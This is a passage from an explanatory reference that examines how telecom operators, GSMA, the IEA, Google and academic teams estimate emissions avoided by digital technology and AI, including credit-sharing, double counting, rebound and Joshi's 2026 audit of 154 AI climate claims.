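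This gets harder as a technology becomes more common, since fewer people remember life without it. According to Bieser and colleagues, Coroamă's team therefore recommends that companies stop claiming savings once a technology is part of everyday life. That would rule out many of the savings GSMA counted from ordinary smartphone use.

### Scaling up from a few users

A trial may not represent everyone, partly because volunteers are unreliable and partly because the saving per user can change as more people adopt a product. Coroamă and colleagues give the example of navigation apps that avoid traffic jams.

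Suppose 10,000 drivers use such an app and each saves 5 litres of fuel a month by taking side streets. Scaling this up to a million drivers gives a forecast of 5 million litres a month. But a million drivers would fill up the side streets, and the saving might fall to 1 litre each, or 1 million litres a month in total. The forecast would then be five times too high, even though the trial result was accurate.

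Other products may become more useful as they spread. A video-conferencing room saves few journeys if hardly anyone else has one, so in principle scaling up can also give too low a figure. People who know that researchers are watching them may behave differently, even if the researchers chose them at random.

Operators make another estimate when they scale national figures down to their own customers. BT estimated savings from telework by combining national statistics with its share of broadband lines. If 3 million people worked from home and BT had a third of the lines, it would count 1 million of them as its customers. That would be wrong if its customers were older than average or lived closer to work. Verizon published a best and a worst case in some years, which at least showed readers how uncertain its figures were.

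### Full or shared credit

In GSMA's report, the Carbon Trust gave mobile technology full credit for each saving. It argued that nobody had found a reliable and consistent way to divide the credit, and that a technology can be said to enable a saving if the product would not work without it. It accepted that several companies might then claim the same saving, but saw this as a problem only if somebody added the claims together.

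Some items do not seem to pass this test. The Carbon Trust assumed that 30% of the world's solar capacity had a mobile connection, and credited mobile technology with all the emissions those panels avoided, 124 Mt. A connection helps owners sell their electricity and spot faults, but solar panels generate power without one. For traffic management, the Carbon Trust used the 14% fall in vehicles entering central London after the city introduced its congestion charge. It divided this fall among the devices that monitor traffic, although drivers were presumably responding mainly to the charge.

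The Carbon Trust also argued that double counting is normal in carbon accounting. A lorry's exhaust, for example, counts towards the footprints of both the haulier and the shop that hired it. Coroamă and colleagues reply, in the second part of their work on method, that emissions and savings call for opposite kinds of caution, because counting a supplier's emissions makes a company responsible for more, while claiming a partner's savings gives it more credit.

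They considered simpler rules for assigning credit before proposing their own. Giving all the credit to the company that developed the service would avoid double counting, but it would ignore everyone else who contributed. Dividing the credit in proportion to cost would include everyone, but companies keep many costs secret, and the most important contribution may have been an idea that cost nothing.

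Their own proposal distinguishes the complete service, the parts made specially for it, and general-purpose equipment. For the complete service, they divide the credit equally among the innovator, the developer, the owner and the operator. Suppose a smart-metering service saves 100,000 tonnes. An electricity company that buys and runs the service would claim half, or 50,000 tonnes, and a software company that invented and developed it would claim the other half. The makers of the meters and the customer app would divide a separate 100,000 tonnes in the same way, and nobody could add their claims to the first two.

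A mobile network that carries the readings is general-purpose equipment, so its operator could claim only to have contributed to a service that saved 100,000 tonnes. Under this rule, most of GSMA's 2,135 Mt would be savings from services to which mobile networks contributed, and dividing the total by the industry's footprint would make little sense.

Coroamă and colleagues admit that they chose equal quarters for convenience, with no evidence that the four roles matter equally. In a later paper, Bieser and co-authors, including Coroamă and Pernilla Bergmark, accept that claiming 100% of a saving is the most practical choice. They ask companies to explain how far each saving depends on others, and to leave out services to which those companies do not contribute substantially.

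### Counting the same saving twice

Double counting also happens within one company's figures when several services reduce the same emissions. Telework reduces the number of commuters on the road, so a navigation app has fewer journeys left to improve. Coroamă and colleagues apply each saving to what remains after the others:

*Combined saving = original emissions × [1 − (1 − first saving) × (1 − second saving) × …]*

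If commuting causes 1,000 tonnes of emissions, telework cuts them by 40% and better navigation by 10%, the combined saving is 460 tonnes (1,000 × [1 − 0.6 × 0.9]), while simple addition gives 500. The error grows with the number of services. For five services that each save 20%, addition gives a saving of 100%, but the combined saving is only 67%.

For lorries and vans, the overlap in GSMA's count is small. The Carbon Trust assumed savings of 10% from better driving, 5% from better routes and 2% from fuller loads. These add up to 17%, but applying them one after another gives 16.2%. Overlaps could matter more for Vodafone, which counted electric vehicles, conference calls, navigation and smart parking, all of which reduce emissions from road transport. Bieser and colleagues found that only one of the eight operators, AT&T, said it systematically removed such overlaps.

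When companies' claims overlap, an investor who adds them up will overstate the total saving. A fund with shares in the thermostat maker, the boiler maker and the network operator from the first section could advertise three times the real saving. The Carbon Trust is right to warn against adding such claims, but GSMA also recommended its method to investors and development banks that want to measure their effect on the climate, and they are the readers most likely to add claims together.

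Coroamă and colleagues think investors may not be able to combine companies' savings across a portfolio until companies agree on how to divide the credit. They reject the suggestion from Mission Innovation, an international clean-energy initiative, that this is easy.

### Leaving out harmful uses

The Carbon Trust chose the uses it expected to avoid the most emissions. It argued that the total was conservative because it left out smaller savings. But the choice also left out nearly all the uses that raise emissions, with ride-hailing a rare exception.

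Suppose an operator provides connections for delivery software that avoids 100,000 tonnes of emissions and for oil-field equipment that adds 80,000. The operator itself emits 20,000 tonnes. Its ratio of avoided emissions to its own is five to one if it reports only the delivery software, but one to one if it also subtracts the emissions added by the oil-field equipment.

Bieser and colleagues found that operators looked only for services that reduce emissions, leaving out others such as personalised advertising and sensors that help farmers keep livestock more intensively. One operator did include the monitoring of oil and gas pipelines, but as a saving, because it reduces maintenance trips.

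Operators also disagree about which helpful services to include. BT counted online shopping because it would be impossible without broadband. That reasoning applies equally to every other operator, but only three of the seven that listed their services counted online shopping. BT also included the emissions it saved by making its SIM cards smaller, although that saving came from its own supply chain and not from anything its customers did.

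To estimate one source of added emissions, Roussilhe started from a McKinsey report that a large oil company had raised its offshore output by 2% with real-time data analysis. If all offshore producers did the same, they would extract another 193 million barrels a year. He used a low figure of 40.7 kg of emissions per barrel and got 7.8 Mt. With the 432 kg that he and his colleagues used for the Microsoft contract in 2026, the same oil would cause 83 Mt. Extending one company's result to a whole industry is no more reliable for added emissions than for savings. Even the higher figure, though, would cancel only about 4% of GSMA's total.

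### Subtracting savings from a company's own footprint

A company with a ratio above one may be tempted to call itself "carbon negative". Suppose an operator emits 1 Mt and its customers avoid 3 Mt. If it subtracts its customers' savings from its own emissions, it reports −2 Mt. The next year its own emissions rise to 1.5 Mt, but it sells more connections and claims 4 Mt of savings. Its net figure improves to −2.5 Mt, although it now emits 50% more.

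The customers have also reported the savings. A haulier that burns less diesel has a smaller footprint, so if the operator also subtracts those tonnes, one real reduction lowers two companies' totals. Bieser and colleagues add that a footprint describes emissions that have occurred, while avoided emissions always depend on a hypothetical scenario. They advise against subtracting avoided emissions from a footprint.

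The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which most large companies use to calculate their footprints, has the same rule. Under its 2011 standard for supply-chain emissions, companies may report avoided emissions but must do so separately, without deducting them from the footprint.

Publishing a ratio avoids the subtraction but creates a different distortion. If customers save 10 Mt and an operator cuts its own emissions from 1 Mt to 0.1 Mt, the ratio jumps from 10 to 100 without customers saving any more. At zero emissions, the ratio is undefined. Verizon and AT&T gave this reason for dropping their target ratios. Six of the eight operators now have targets in tonnes, such as AT&T's target of a billion tonnes between 2018 and 2035. These targets avoid the problem with the ratio, but an operator can still move closer to them by counting more services.

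### What the rules require

The ITU published its most detailed standard for such claims, L.1480, in December 2022. An earlier standard from 2014 covered single services and gave little guidance on the disputes above. Bieser and colleagues describe how L.1480 deals with several of them:

| Question | Position in L.1480 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Use a projection, based on recognised scenarios where possible; use several baselines if they are equally likely |
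| Credit | Describe what each company contributed, without dividing the tonnes |
| The service's own footprint | Subtract it from the saving |
| Rebound | Depends on the type of assessment: from identifying the effects in words to estimating their size |
| Ratio of savings to footprint | Not covered |

Under L.1480, the saving from the thermostat in the first section would fall from 200 kg to 180 kg, to allow for its 20 kg footprint. In the simplest type of assessment, the company could describe the 50 kg rebound in words without deducting it. The boiler maker and the network operator could still each claim to have helped achieve the same saving. The standard makes claims easier to examine, but two companies that follow it can still publish different figures for the same product.

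By 2024 researchers had tried L.1480 on a few cases, including telework, but the eight operators had not yet used it. Meanwhile, the industry's claims had grown. Shortly before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, GSMA's *Underused Smart Tech Could Contribute 40% of Required Carbon Emission Savings* estimated that connectivity and mobile technology could save about 11 Gt by 2030. This was a potential saving, unlike the 2,135 Mt, and the estimate assumed that the world would halve its emissions by 2030. World emissions have risen since 2021.

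*Enablement effect 2.0* (2026), from the association's research arm, GSMA Intelligence, uses an approach aligned with L.1480 to assess the net effect of digital technology in manufacturing, transport, energy, buildings and farming. It no longer has a separate category for "living, working and health", which was the largest in 2019 at 828 Mt and included accommodation sharing and video calls. The public summary does not highlight a new ratio to replace ten to one.

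GSMA Intelligence also compares every region with a path to net-zero emissions in 2050 and calculates the cuts each needs by 2030. This is useful for planning, but the cuts a region needs are different from the cuts a technology causes. If a country has to cut 100 Mt and its connected factories save 10 Mt, the factories provide a tenth of the cut. But if they would have saved 6 Mt with ordinary equipment, digital technology caused only 4 Mt of the saving.

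European Union law regulates some of these claims when companies make them to consumers. A directive adopted in 2024, which member states had to apply from September 2026, prohibits companies from claiming that a product has a neutral or positive climate effect because of carbon offsets. It also restricts vague claims such as "climate friendly". Avoided emissions are not offsets, and the directive does not prescribe how to calculate them. A separate proposal would have required independent checks before companies could make environmental claims to consumers, but negotiations on it stalled in June 2025.

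The EU's 2021 criteria for green investments set a more demanding test for digital products meant to cut emissions. If alternatives are already on sale, the product must save substantially more emissions over its whole life than the best of them, and an independent party must verify the savings. A route planner that saves 10% of a lorry's fuel would get credit for only 2 percentage points if the best rival already saved 8%. In its count, GSMA compares lorries that use a route planner with lorries that don't.

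## How forecasts of AI's climate benefit are built

Forecasts of AI's climate benefit rest on the same argument as GeSI's reports, that computing will save more emissions than it causes. Google has said that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, a figure based on a consultancy's experience with its clients. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) uses case studies to estimate a possible saving of 1.4 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2035. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of how quickly people take up new products to estimate a possible saving of 3.2 to 5.4 Gt of CO2e a year by 2035.

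### Google's 5 to 10%

Google's representatives wrote that "research shows" scaling up proven applications of AI could achieve this cut, and that the cut would equal the annual emissions of the European Union. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, traced the references to a 2021 blog post by BCG, the consultancy that had done the analysis for *SMARTer 2020*. BCG had extrapolated the figure from its "experience with clients". To check it, an outsider would need to know what the clients saved, how they differed from other companies, and whether BCG deducted anything for rebound. Like the volunteers in smart-meter trials, companies that pay a consultancy for an AI project probably have good data and a reason to act on the results.

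Google and BCG used the same range in a joint report in 2023. Stern and colleagues convert it to 2.6 to 5.3 Gt and compare it with a 2019 study by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, which found 1.5 to 4%, or 1 to 2.5 Gt. Stern and colleagues object that neither study was peer-reviewed or disclosed its full method, and that both came from companies that sell AI. The percentages also refer to different totals. Dividing the tonnes by the percentages gives world emissions of about 53 Gt for Google's figure and more than 60 Gt for Microsoft's.

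Joshi last records the claim in a policy roadmap that Google addressed to the European Union in April 2025, four years after BCG's post and less than five years before the target date. His report, published in February 2026, does not show whether Google has since dropped the figure. Joshi has his own position in this debate, as his report's supporters include Friends of the Earth and other campaign groups.

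Google also paid for a European estimate, which covers all digital technology. Implement Consulting Group's *Digital Decarbonisation* (2022) states that 20 to 25% of the cuts the EU needs to reach net zero, or 700 to 900 Mt, "will require some degree of digital enablement". Electrification accounts for 350 to 450 Mt of this and energy efficiency for 250 to 300 Mt. Most of the rest comes from digital substitutes such as video calls.

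The figure of a fifth or more is the share of cuts that require some digital enablement, not the share that digital tools could supply. Suppose that replacing a petrol car with an electric one saves 2 tonnes of emissions a year, and that software which charges the car when electricity is clean saves another 0.1 tonnes. If the grid could not cope with millions of electric cars without such software, the whole 2.1 tonnes would count as requiring digital enablement, even though most of the saving comes from the car and the power stations.

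Unlike GeSI, Implement Consulting Group declined to publish a ratio of savings to emissions. Its reasons included the familiar problems of dividing credit for the savings and leaving out harmful uses. It still concluded that any such calculation would show savings many times larger than the emissions, which is hard to know if the savings are, as it wrote, "virtually impossible to define and quantify".

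### The International Energy Agency's 1.4 Gt

The agency's analysts started with uses of AI that already exist and with case studies of what those uses save. They then estimated the effect if whole sectors adopted them by 2035, which they call the Widespread Adoption Case. The resulting 1.4 Gt is about 4% of the energy sector's emissions in that year. (The agency has also used a figure of around 5%, which Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes.)

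| Sector | Where the saving comes from | Some of the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | One-third from lower direct emissions, mainly in heavy industry; two-thirds from lower electricity use, mainly in light industry | Savings of 2 to 6% in heavy industry and over 10% in some high-technology branches, such as machinery |
| Transport | About a third each from road freight, from cars and buses, and from planes, ships and trains | 50 to 70% of road freight fleets adopt the tools; better routes or driving save 5 to 10% |
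| Buildings | Mostly better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning | Savings of around 10%; much lower adoption in homes than in offices and shops |

Industry and transport provide the largest savings. The total covers only carbon dioxide from these three sectors, so it leaves out the methane leaks that AI could help oil and gas companies find. AI's supporters often cite leak detection. The IEA estimates that continuous detection could avoid the equivalent of about 60 Mt of carbon dioxide a year, which is small beside the 4.2 Gt of methane emissions from fossil fuels.

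The savings per user, a few percent, are small compared with those in earlier forecasts. Accenture had assumed that automation could cut emissions from industrial processes by up to 50%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the adoption rate, and the agency gives a break-even point, which the SMART reports never did. It calculates that the savings would equal its central projection of data-centre emissions if companies adopted the tools in about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-technology industry and 15% of other light industry. In 2035, researchers could check whether adoption had reached those shares without having to estimate what world emissions would have been in the absence of AI.

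At full adoption, the 1.4 Gt would be nearly five times data-centre emissions in the central projection, and three times those in a projection with faster growth. The agency's web summary, *AI and climate change*, gives the ratio as four, which is also the result of dividing 1.4 Gt by the 350 Mt that the agency now projects for 2035. The comparison makes AI's emissions look higher by including data centres that store files and stream films, but it leaves out emissions from making the chips and buildings.

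A more serious problem is that the ratio compares data-centre emissions the agency expects with savings it does not expect. The agency writes that there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure the wide adoption these savings depend on. Companies often lack the data, sensors or trained staff, and regulation or security rules can hinder adoption. Unless these conditions change, the agency thinks the total effect could be "marginal" even in 2035.

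The 1.4 Gt also includes no deduction for rebound. The IEA shows a low and a high rebound case in a separate chart but does not estimate an upper limit. One of its examples is a hypothetical $10 fall in the price of a barrel of oil, which would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million cars emit. AI could lower the cost of producing oil. In the same Widespread Adoption Case, it cuts the cost of a new deepwater oil project by up to 10%, or about $2.50 a barrel at the agency's figures.

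Driverless cars are another example. The agency reports that smoother driving and better routes could cut a car's fuel use by over 20%. Travelling 25% farther would cancel out a 20% saving. Cars could travel farther because people can read or sleep on the way, or because people switch from trains and buses.

The agency has sometimes sounded more confident in public than in its written report, where it says that rebound effects could negate the savings from AI in energy. In a video presentation that Joshi quotes, it said the potential savings would "far outweigh" the direct emissions even with rebound effects, if the right conditions were in place.

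### The 2026 update: savings against economic growth

A year later, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave the agency's estimate in units of energy. Widespread adoption would save around 14 exajoules (EJ, each equal to 278 TWh) in 2035, roughly 3% of the energy the world's final users consume.

Spencer and colleagues also estimated an effect that the 2025 forecast had left out. If AI makes workers more productive, the economy grows and people buy more goods, travel and heating. Economists at the OECD estimated that AI could make the world economy 1.3 to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. Spencer and colleagues put these results into the agency's energy models and found that energy demand would be 0.9 to 2.6% higher. Demand rises less than output because much of the extra growth occurs in services and in rich countries, where extra income adds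 little to energy use.

| Effect of AI in 2035 | Low (EJ) | High (EJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra energy demand from economic growth | 6 | 19 |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Possible savings with widespread adoption | 14 | 14 |

The savings exceed the other two effects combined by 5.5 EJ in the low case and fall short of them by 11 EJ in the high case. Spencer and colleagues decline to calculate a net figure because the three estimates differ so much in scope and certainty. They are right that the sum would be crude, since some data-centre electricity has nothing to do with AI and emissions depend on the energy source. But the table shows that AI could raise or lower total energy use even if every company adopted the energy-saving tools.

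The scenarios in the agency's main publication, the *World Energy Outlook*, include the electricity for data centres but neither the savings from AI nor the extra economic growth, which shows that the agency trusts the electricity figure most.

Adoption of AI-based climate solutions remains slow. In a survey of energy companies, the IEA found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using more AI. It also found that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, so developers often cannot get the data they need. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow adoption with the rapid growth of AI-focused data centres.

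### Stern and colleagues: faster adoption of clean products

Stern and his co-authors at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq asked how much AI could speed up the adoption of low-carbon products and improve their performance. They studied three sectors that together cause about half of world emissions.

| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (Gt) | What AI does in the model | Saving in 2035 (Gt) |
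|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | Gets up to 20% more electricity from wind turbines and solar panels | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Makes substitutes tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | Encourages shared travel; makes electric cars cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | 27.2 | | 3.2–5.4 |

In the model, new products spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. A product's place on the curve depends on how affordable it is, how attractive it is and how easily people can get it. Stern and colleagues rated each of these on a five-step scale from −2 to +2, which gives 125 possible combinations. They weighted the three ratings differently in each sector, partly on expert advice, and used the history of similar technologies to convert each combined score into a market share.

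For example, a meat substitute could be rated on price, appeal and availability, with invented weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. Without AI, it scores −1 for price, −1 for appeal and 0 for availability. The weighted total is −0.8, which the curve might convert into a market share of 10%. If AI helps chemists find a protein with a better texture, the appeal rating might rise to +1. The total would then be −0.2, and the share might be 25%. In the model, the extra 15 percentage points would be the effect of AI.

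The calculation that uses the ratings is systematic, but the ratings are judgements about things nobody can measure yet, such as how appealing an undiscovered protein will be in 2035.

The baseline is stricter than in some earlier forecasts. It assumes that governments keep the climate pledges they have announced, so cuts those pledges would bring anyway are not counted as savings from AI. The authors calculate that AI could close 36% of the gap between this baseline and an ambitious path for cutting emissions in the three sectors. If the gap were 10 Gt in 2035, for example, AI would save 3.6 Gt. Joshi describes this figure as a 36% reduction in global emissions, which would be a far larger saving.

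The paper's estimate leaves out rebound effects and any growth in high-emission industries that AI might support. The paper mentions that rebound can also be positive, for instance if efficiency frees up energy for capturing carbon, and suggests that including such effects would increase the saving. It does not estimate how much ordinary rebound would reduce the saving, though most of the evidence concerns that kind.

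On the other side of the comparison, they estimate that data centres and AI will add 0.4 to 1.6 Gt of emissions. They made cautious assumptions, holding emissions factors at their 2022 level and giving technology companies no credit for contracts with wind and solar farms. The upper figure is more than four times the 350 Mt that the International Energy Agency projects.

### Meat and dairy, step by step

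The meat and dairy estimate is the easiest to reconstruct. Stern and colleagues expect substitutes to reach 8–14% of the market by 2035 without AI. In an ambitious scenario, AI improves taste and texture, and the share rises to 18–33%. In a highly ambitious scenario, AI also lowers production costs until every type of substitute is as cheap as the original, and the share reaches 27–50%.

Multiplying the extra market share by the sector's 8.7 Gt of emissions nearly reproduces the published savings.

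| Scenario | Share without AI | Share with AI | Extra share | Extra share × 8.7 Gt | Published saving (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, low | 8% | 18% | 10 points | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Ambitious, high | 14% | 33% | 19 points | 1.65 | 1.6 |
| Highly ambitious, low | 8% | 27% | 19 points | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| Highly ambitious, high | 14% | 50% | 36 points | 3.13 | 3.0 |

The close match suggests that the model deducts little for the emissions from making the substitutes, or that growing demand for meat offsets the deduction. If substitutes caused a fifth as many emissions as the food they replaced, and nothing else changed, the highest saving in the table would fall from 3.1 to 2.5 Gt.

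The adoption rate matters much more. Each percentage point of market share adds about 87 Mt to the forecast saving, so four points would roughly equal the International Energy Agency's projection of emissions from all data centres in 2035. Meat and dairy also account for 2.1 of the 2.2 Gt between the forecast's low end (3.2 Gt) and its high end (5.4 Gt). Where the saving falls in that range therefore depends almost entirely on how many people replace meat and dairy with alternatives that AI has helped develop.

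Reaching half the world market by 2035 would be unusually fast. The IEA found that energy technologies such as solar panels, nuclear power and air conditioning took more than 20 years, on average, to go from their first commercial sale to a 20% share of a single leading market. Diets can change faster than power stations because people buy food every week and don't have to wait for old equipment to wear out. But people are attached to what they eat, and the model assumes the change will happen worldwide.

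Without meat and dairy, the forecast falls to 2.3 to 2.4 Gt, and three-quarters of that comes from getting more electricity out of wind turbines and solar panels. The assumed gain of 20% also looks generous. Software can only make better use of the available wind and sunlight, by spotting faults, adjusting turbines to the wind and helping grid operators avoid switching off wind and solar farms when there is too much power. To gain 20% only by avoiding such shutdowns, operators would have to be wasting a sixth of the possible output today. The 20% is also the top of the paper's own range. If the average gain were 10%, the saving from wind and solar would be about 0.9 Gt.

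The paper also cites a finding by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that AI raised the economic value of wind power by 20%. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a wind farm can sell its electricity for more without generating more of it.

The estimate for cars is much smaller but relies on the familiar hope that people will share journeys. Carpooling and other shared travel account for about 0.4 Gt, which would require them to cut emissions from light vehicles by roughly an eighth. French carpooling platforms arranged hardly any of the country's car journeys in 2022, despite subsidies. The estimate for electric cars is more cautious. In the model, AI raises their adoption by 25 to 28 percentage points but saves only 0.2 Gt, probably because old petrol cars stay on the road for years.

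### Why the forecasts do not confirm one another

In 2025 Amy Luers, who leads sustainability science at Microsoft, published a comment in *Nature*. According to Joshi, she cited both Stern's team and the International Energy Agency in arguing that AI would bring a net climate benefit and greatly speed up progress towards global climate goals. Because her argument relies on their estimates, it adds no further evidence for them. Microsoft also has a large interest in the answer, as the sponsors of the SMART reports did.

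The two earlier estimates also don't support each other much, because they mostly count different things. The agency's 1.4 Gt comes from factories, transport and buildings. Most of the saving Stern's team found comes from food and from the output of wind and solar farms, which the agency's figure leaves out. The estimates overlap mainly on cars. The agency attributes about a third of its transport saving to cars and buses, which must be less than 0.5 Gt because its total for all sectors is 1.4 Gt. Stern's team found 0.5 to 0.6 Gt for light vehicles alone.

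| Forecast | Main input | Saving | Rebound | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and BCG | Experience with clients | 5–10% of world emissions by 2030 | No published deduction in the sources behind the claim | Proven uses spread widely |
| International Energy Agency | Case studies of existing uses | 1.4 Gt in 2035 | Shown separately, not subtracted | Companies overcome barriers that the agency does not expect to fall by themselves |
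| Stern and colleagues | Ratings of price, appeal and availability | 3.2–5.4 Gt a year by 2035 | Left out | Governments steer AI towards these uses |

Forecasts of AI's climate benefit still use several methods from the SMART reports. They describe potential savings, assume wide adoption, and apply results from a few well-documented cases to whole sectors. They also attribute savings entirely to AI when those savings depend on other things too. A better meat substitute, for example, needs factories, investors and people willing to cook it as well as a computer model.

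The newer work is better in important ways. McKinsey counted the whole saving from any measure that needed digital technology, whereas Stern and colleagues estimate how widely each product would be adopted without AI and count only the savings from the extra adoption that AI brings. They and the agency also report AI's emissions alongside its savings, with several scenarios for those emissions, so readers can compare pessimistic and optimistic cases.

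The authors are also more independent, with some qualifications. Governments fund the International Energy Agency, but Google and Microsoft both contributed to its 2025 report, and its reviewers included staff from OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta. The reviewers also included Jonathan Koomey, Eric Masanet and Vlad Coroamă, who have all corrected exaggerated claims about digital technology. Six of the eight authors on Stern's team work for Systemiq. Their paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It criticises Google and Microsoft for not disclosing their methods in full, but its own data, which Systemiq stores, are not public "due to reasons of sensitivity".

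LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* repeats that the savings would outweigh AI's emissions if people apply AI effectively in key areas. Systemiq's announcement warns that without active public policy, companies may have little commercial incentive to apply it that way. This condition is substantial because a company can earn money by selling chatbots or advertising whether or not anybody uses AI to run a power grid.

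### Savings from technologies that do not exist yet

Supporters of AI often argue that its greatest climate benefit will come from discoveries, such as a better battery or a way to make low-emission cement. Joshi reports that some prominent figures go further and claim that a "superintelligent" AI will find a solution to climate change. If that is right, every forecast described so far is too low.

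Evidence supports the argument. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, whereas laboratories had worked out about 170,000 in 50 years. GNoME, another DeepMind system, identified more than 2 million possible crystal structures, some of which could be useful in batteries or solar cells. An automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory made 41 new materials and adjusted its experiments when they failed. The potential benefit is also large. Stern and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations.

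A discovery reduces emissions only once people use it, and energy technologies have been slow to reach that stage. The IEA found that the technologies it studied took over 30 years on average to get from invention to first commercial use, and then another 20 years or more to reach a mass market. AI can shorten the search for a new battery material, but the material still has to work inside a battery, survive thousands of charges and fit into a factory's production line. Each of these steps takes physical testing and money.

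AlphaFold also learned from a large public collection of reliable experimental results, which energy researchers often lack. Only about 1% of energy patents between 2020 and 2022 mentioned AI. This figure probably understates the use of AI, since some battery companies use it without advertising it, and the data end before the most capable current systems appeared.

Suppose AI brings a new kind of cement to market five years earlier, and the cement eventually cuts emissions by 500 Mt a year. If it spreads at the same pace as it would have later, the total saving from the earlier start is five years' worth, or 2.5 Gt. The expected saving is 1.25 Gt if the chance of success is 50%, and 0.25 Gt if it is 10%. If the cement first goes on sale in 2036, the saving in 2035 is zero in every case.

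Nobody has a reliable way to estimate those inputs. The history of older inventions is a poor guide if AI changes how quickly people invent things. The baseline is just as uncertain, because other researchers might have found the same cement a year later without AI. A forecast would also have to include discoveries that raise emissions. A method for finding better battery materials could also lead to cheaper ways to drill. The IEA reports that Chevron now builds geological models of oil and gas reservoirs in hours instead of months.

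The agency excludes breakthroughs from its 1.4 Gt figure. Stern's team includes a few, assuming in its scenarios that AI will find better proteins and cheaper battery materials by 2035. Those discoveries are inputs to the model, which calculates only what would follow if they happened.

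## Testing whether AI computing pays back its emissions

Many smaller claims underlie the forecasts of AI's climate benefit, such as the claim that AI saves a cruise line 5% of its fuel. Joshi collected 154 of them for *The AI Climate Hoax*, the February 2026 report in which he also traced Google's figure of 5 to 10% to a consultancy's blog post. He recorded the evidence cited for each claim and the kind of AI it concerned.

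The claims came from eight sources: two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI*, the paper by Stern and colleagues, Google's 2025 environmental report, and four publications by Microsoft or its staff. If a claim cited several references, Joshi recorded the strongest. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research. Another 29% cited company publications, 8% cited news media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers, and 36% cited nothing.

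Some of the references were very weak. The IEA wrote that AI tools could cut wasted building materials by up to 50%. Joshi followed the reference to the website of a firm that estimates construction costs and found no primary evidence there. The cruise line's 5% fuel saving came from a maritime website that names no authors. The saving may well be real, but readers cannot find out how it was measured.

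Joshi also found that 150 of the 154 claims (97%) concerned what he calls traditional AI, which is close to what this reference calls task-specific AI. It includes models that forecast wind or recognise objects in satellite images. The other four concerned consumer chatbots and similar general-purpose tools, and all came from a guide that Microsoft published in 2023. One was that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, helps people write code up to 55% faster, a claim about speed rather than emissions. Joshi found no case in which a tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had produced a substantial, verified cut in emissions.

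### How far the audit can be trusted

The report had support from campaign groups that oppose fossil fuels and disinformation, and its language is openly hostile to the industry. However, Joshi published his data and coding rules, so readers can check his classifications.

Joshi's percentages are based on the number of claims, regardless of how many tonnes each one involves. Suppose a company makes one well-documented claim to save 1,000 Mt and nine undocumented claims to save 1 Mt each. By Joshi's method, 90% of its claims lack evidence, although the documented claim accounts for 99% of the tonnes. He also looked only at written examples, leaving out modelled totals such as the IEA's 1.4 Gt. He argues that weak examples cast doubt on the models too, since the models often build on them.

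A citation is also only a rough guide to whether a claim is true. A published paper may report only a simulation, while a company with no paper to cite may have good meter readings. *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026), from the campaign group Stand.earth, goes further than the data allow when it calls 74% of the claims "unproven", because that figure is the share that cited no published research. Joshi himself writes that many examples include measured reductions in emissions.

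The 97% figure depends partly on how Joshi defined traditional AI. He classed as traditional 17 claims in which the type of AI was unclear, because none involved a consumer chatbot. Without them, the share is still 97% (133 of 137). He also counted narrow generative systems as traditional, such as a chatbot that answers questions only from the reports of the UN's climate panel. Developers usually build such a chatbot by giving a general-purpose model a limited set of documents, so some of the "traditional" savings may depend on the kind of AI he criticises.

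Still, Microsoft and Google sell general-purpose models and had every reason to mention savings from them. In 2025 they evidently had few good examples.

Desmarais reported in *AI greenwashing* that Euronews had asked OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and the IEA how they cite climate estimates, but her article contains no replies. Two months after the audit, five Google executives set out the company's position in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). They cite the savings estimated by Stern's team and expect AI's environmental benefits to "vastly outweigh its costs" if people develop and use it responsibly. But they accept that a net benefit "isn't an inherent trait of the technology", which is closer to Joshi's view than Google's earlier claims were.

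### Whether savings from one kind of AI can justify another

Joshi mainly argues that if the AI that saves emissions is not the AI that drives the growth of data centres, savings from the first cannot justify emissions from the second. He quotes David Rolnick, a co-founder of the research network Climate Change AI, who wrote, "We can have the former without the latter". This argument would matter even if all 154 claims were true.

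Suppose task-specific AI saves 100 Mt of emissions a year and causes 5 Mt, while general-purpose AI saves 10 Mt and causes 50 Mt. A company could truthfully say that AI as a whole saves a net 55 Mt a year. But that combined figure doesn't show that general-purpose AI adds a net 40 Mt, or that the net saving would be 95 Mt without it.

The argument depends on evidence that the two kinds of AI differ greatly in their energy use. Joshi cites scenarios by Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, which project that generative AI will use 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. Measurements are scarcer than projections. In an interview for *AI That Helps the Climate Is Very Different* (Jungblut, 2026), Joshi said he had found no reliable figures for traditional AI's energy use but assumed it was "not massive".

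That assumption is probably right for uses such as forecasting wind or routing lorries. These must consume less energy than task-specific AI as a whole, which also includes choosing advertisements and recommending videos. But companies do not publish the figures needed to confirm this.

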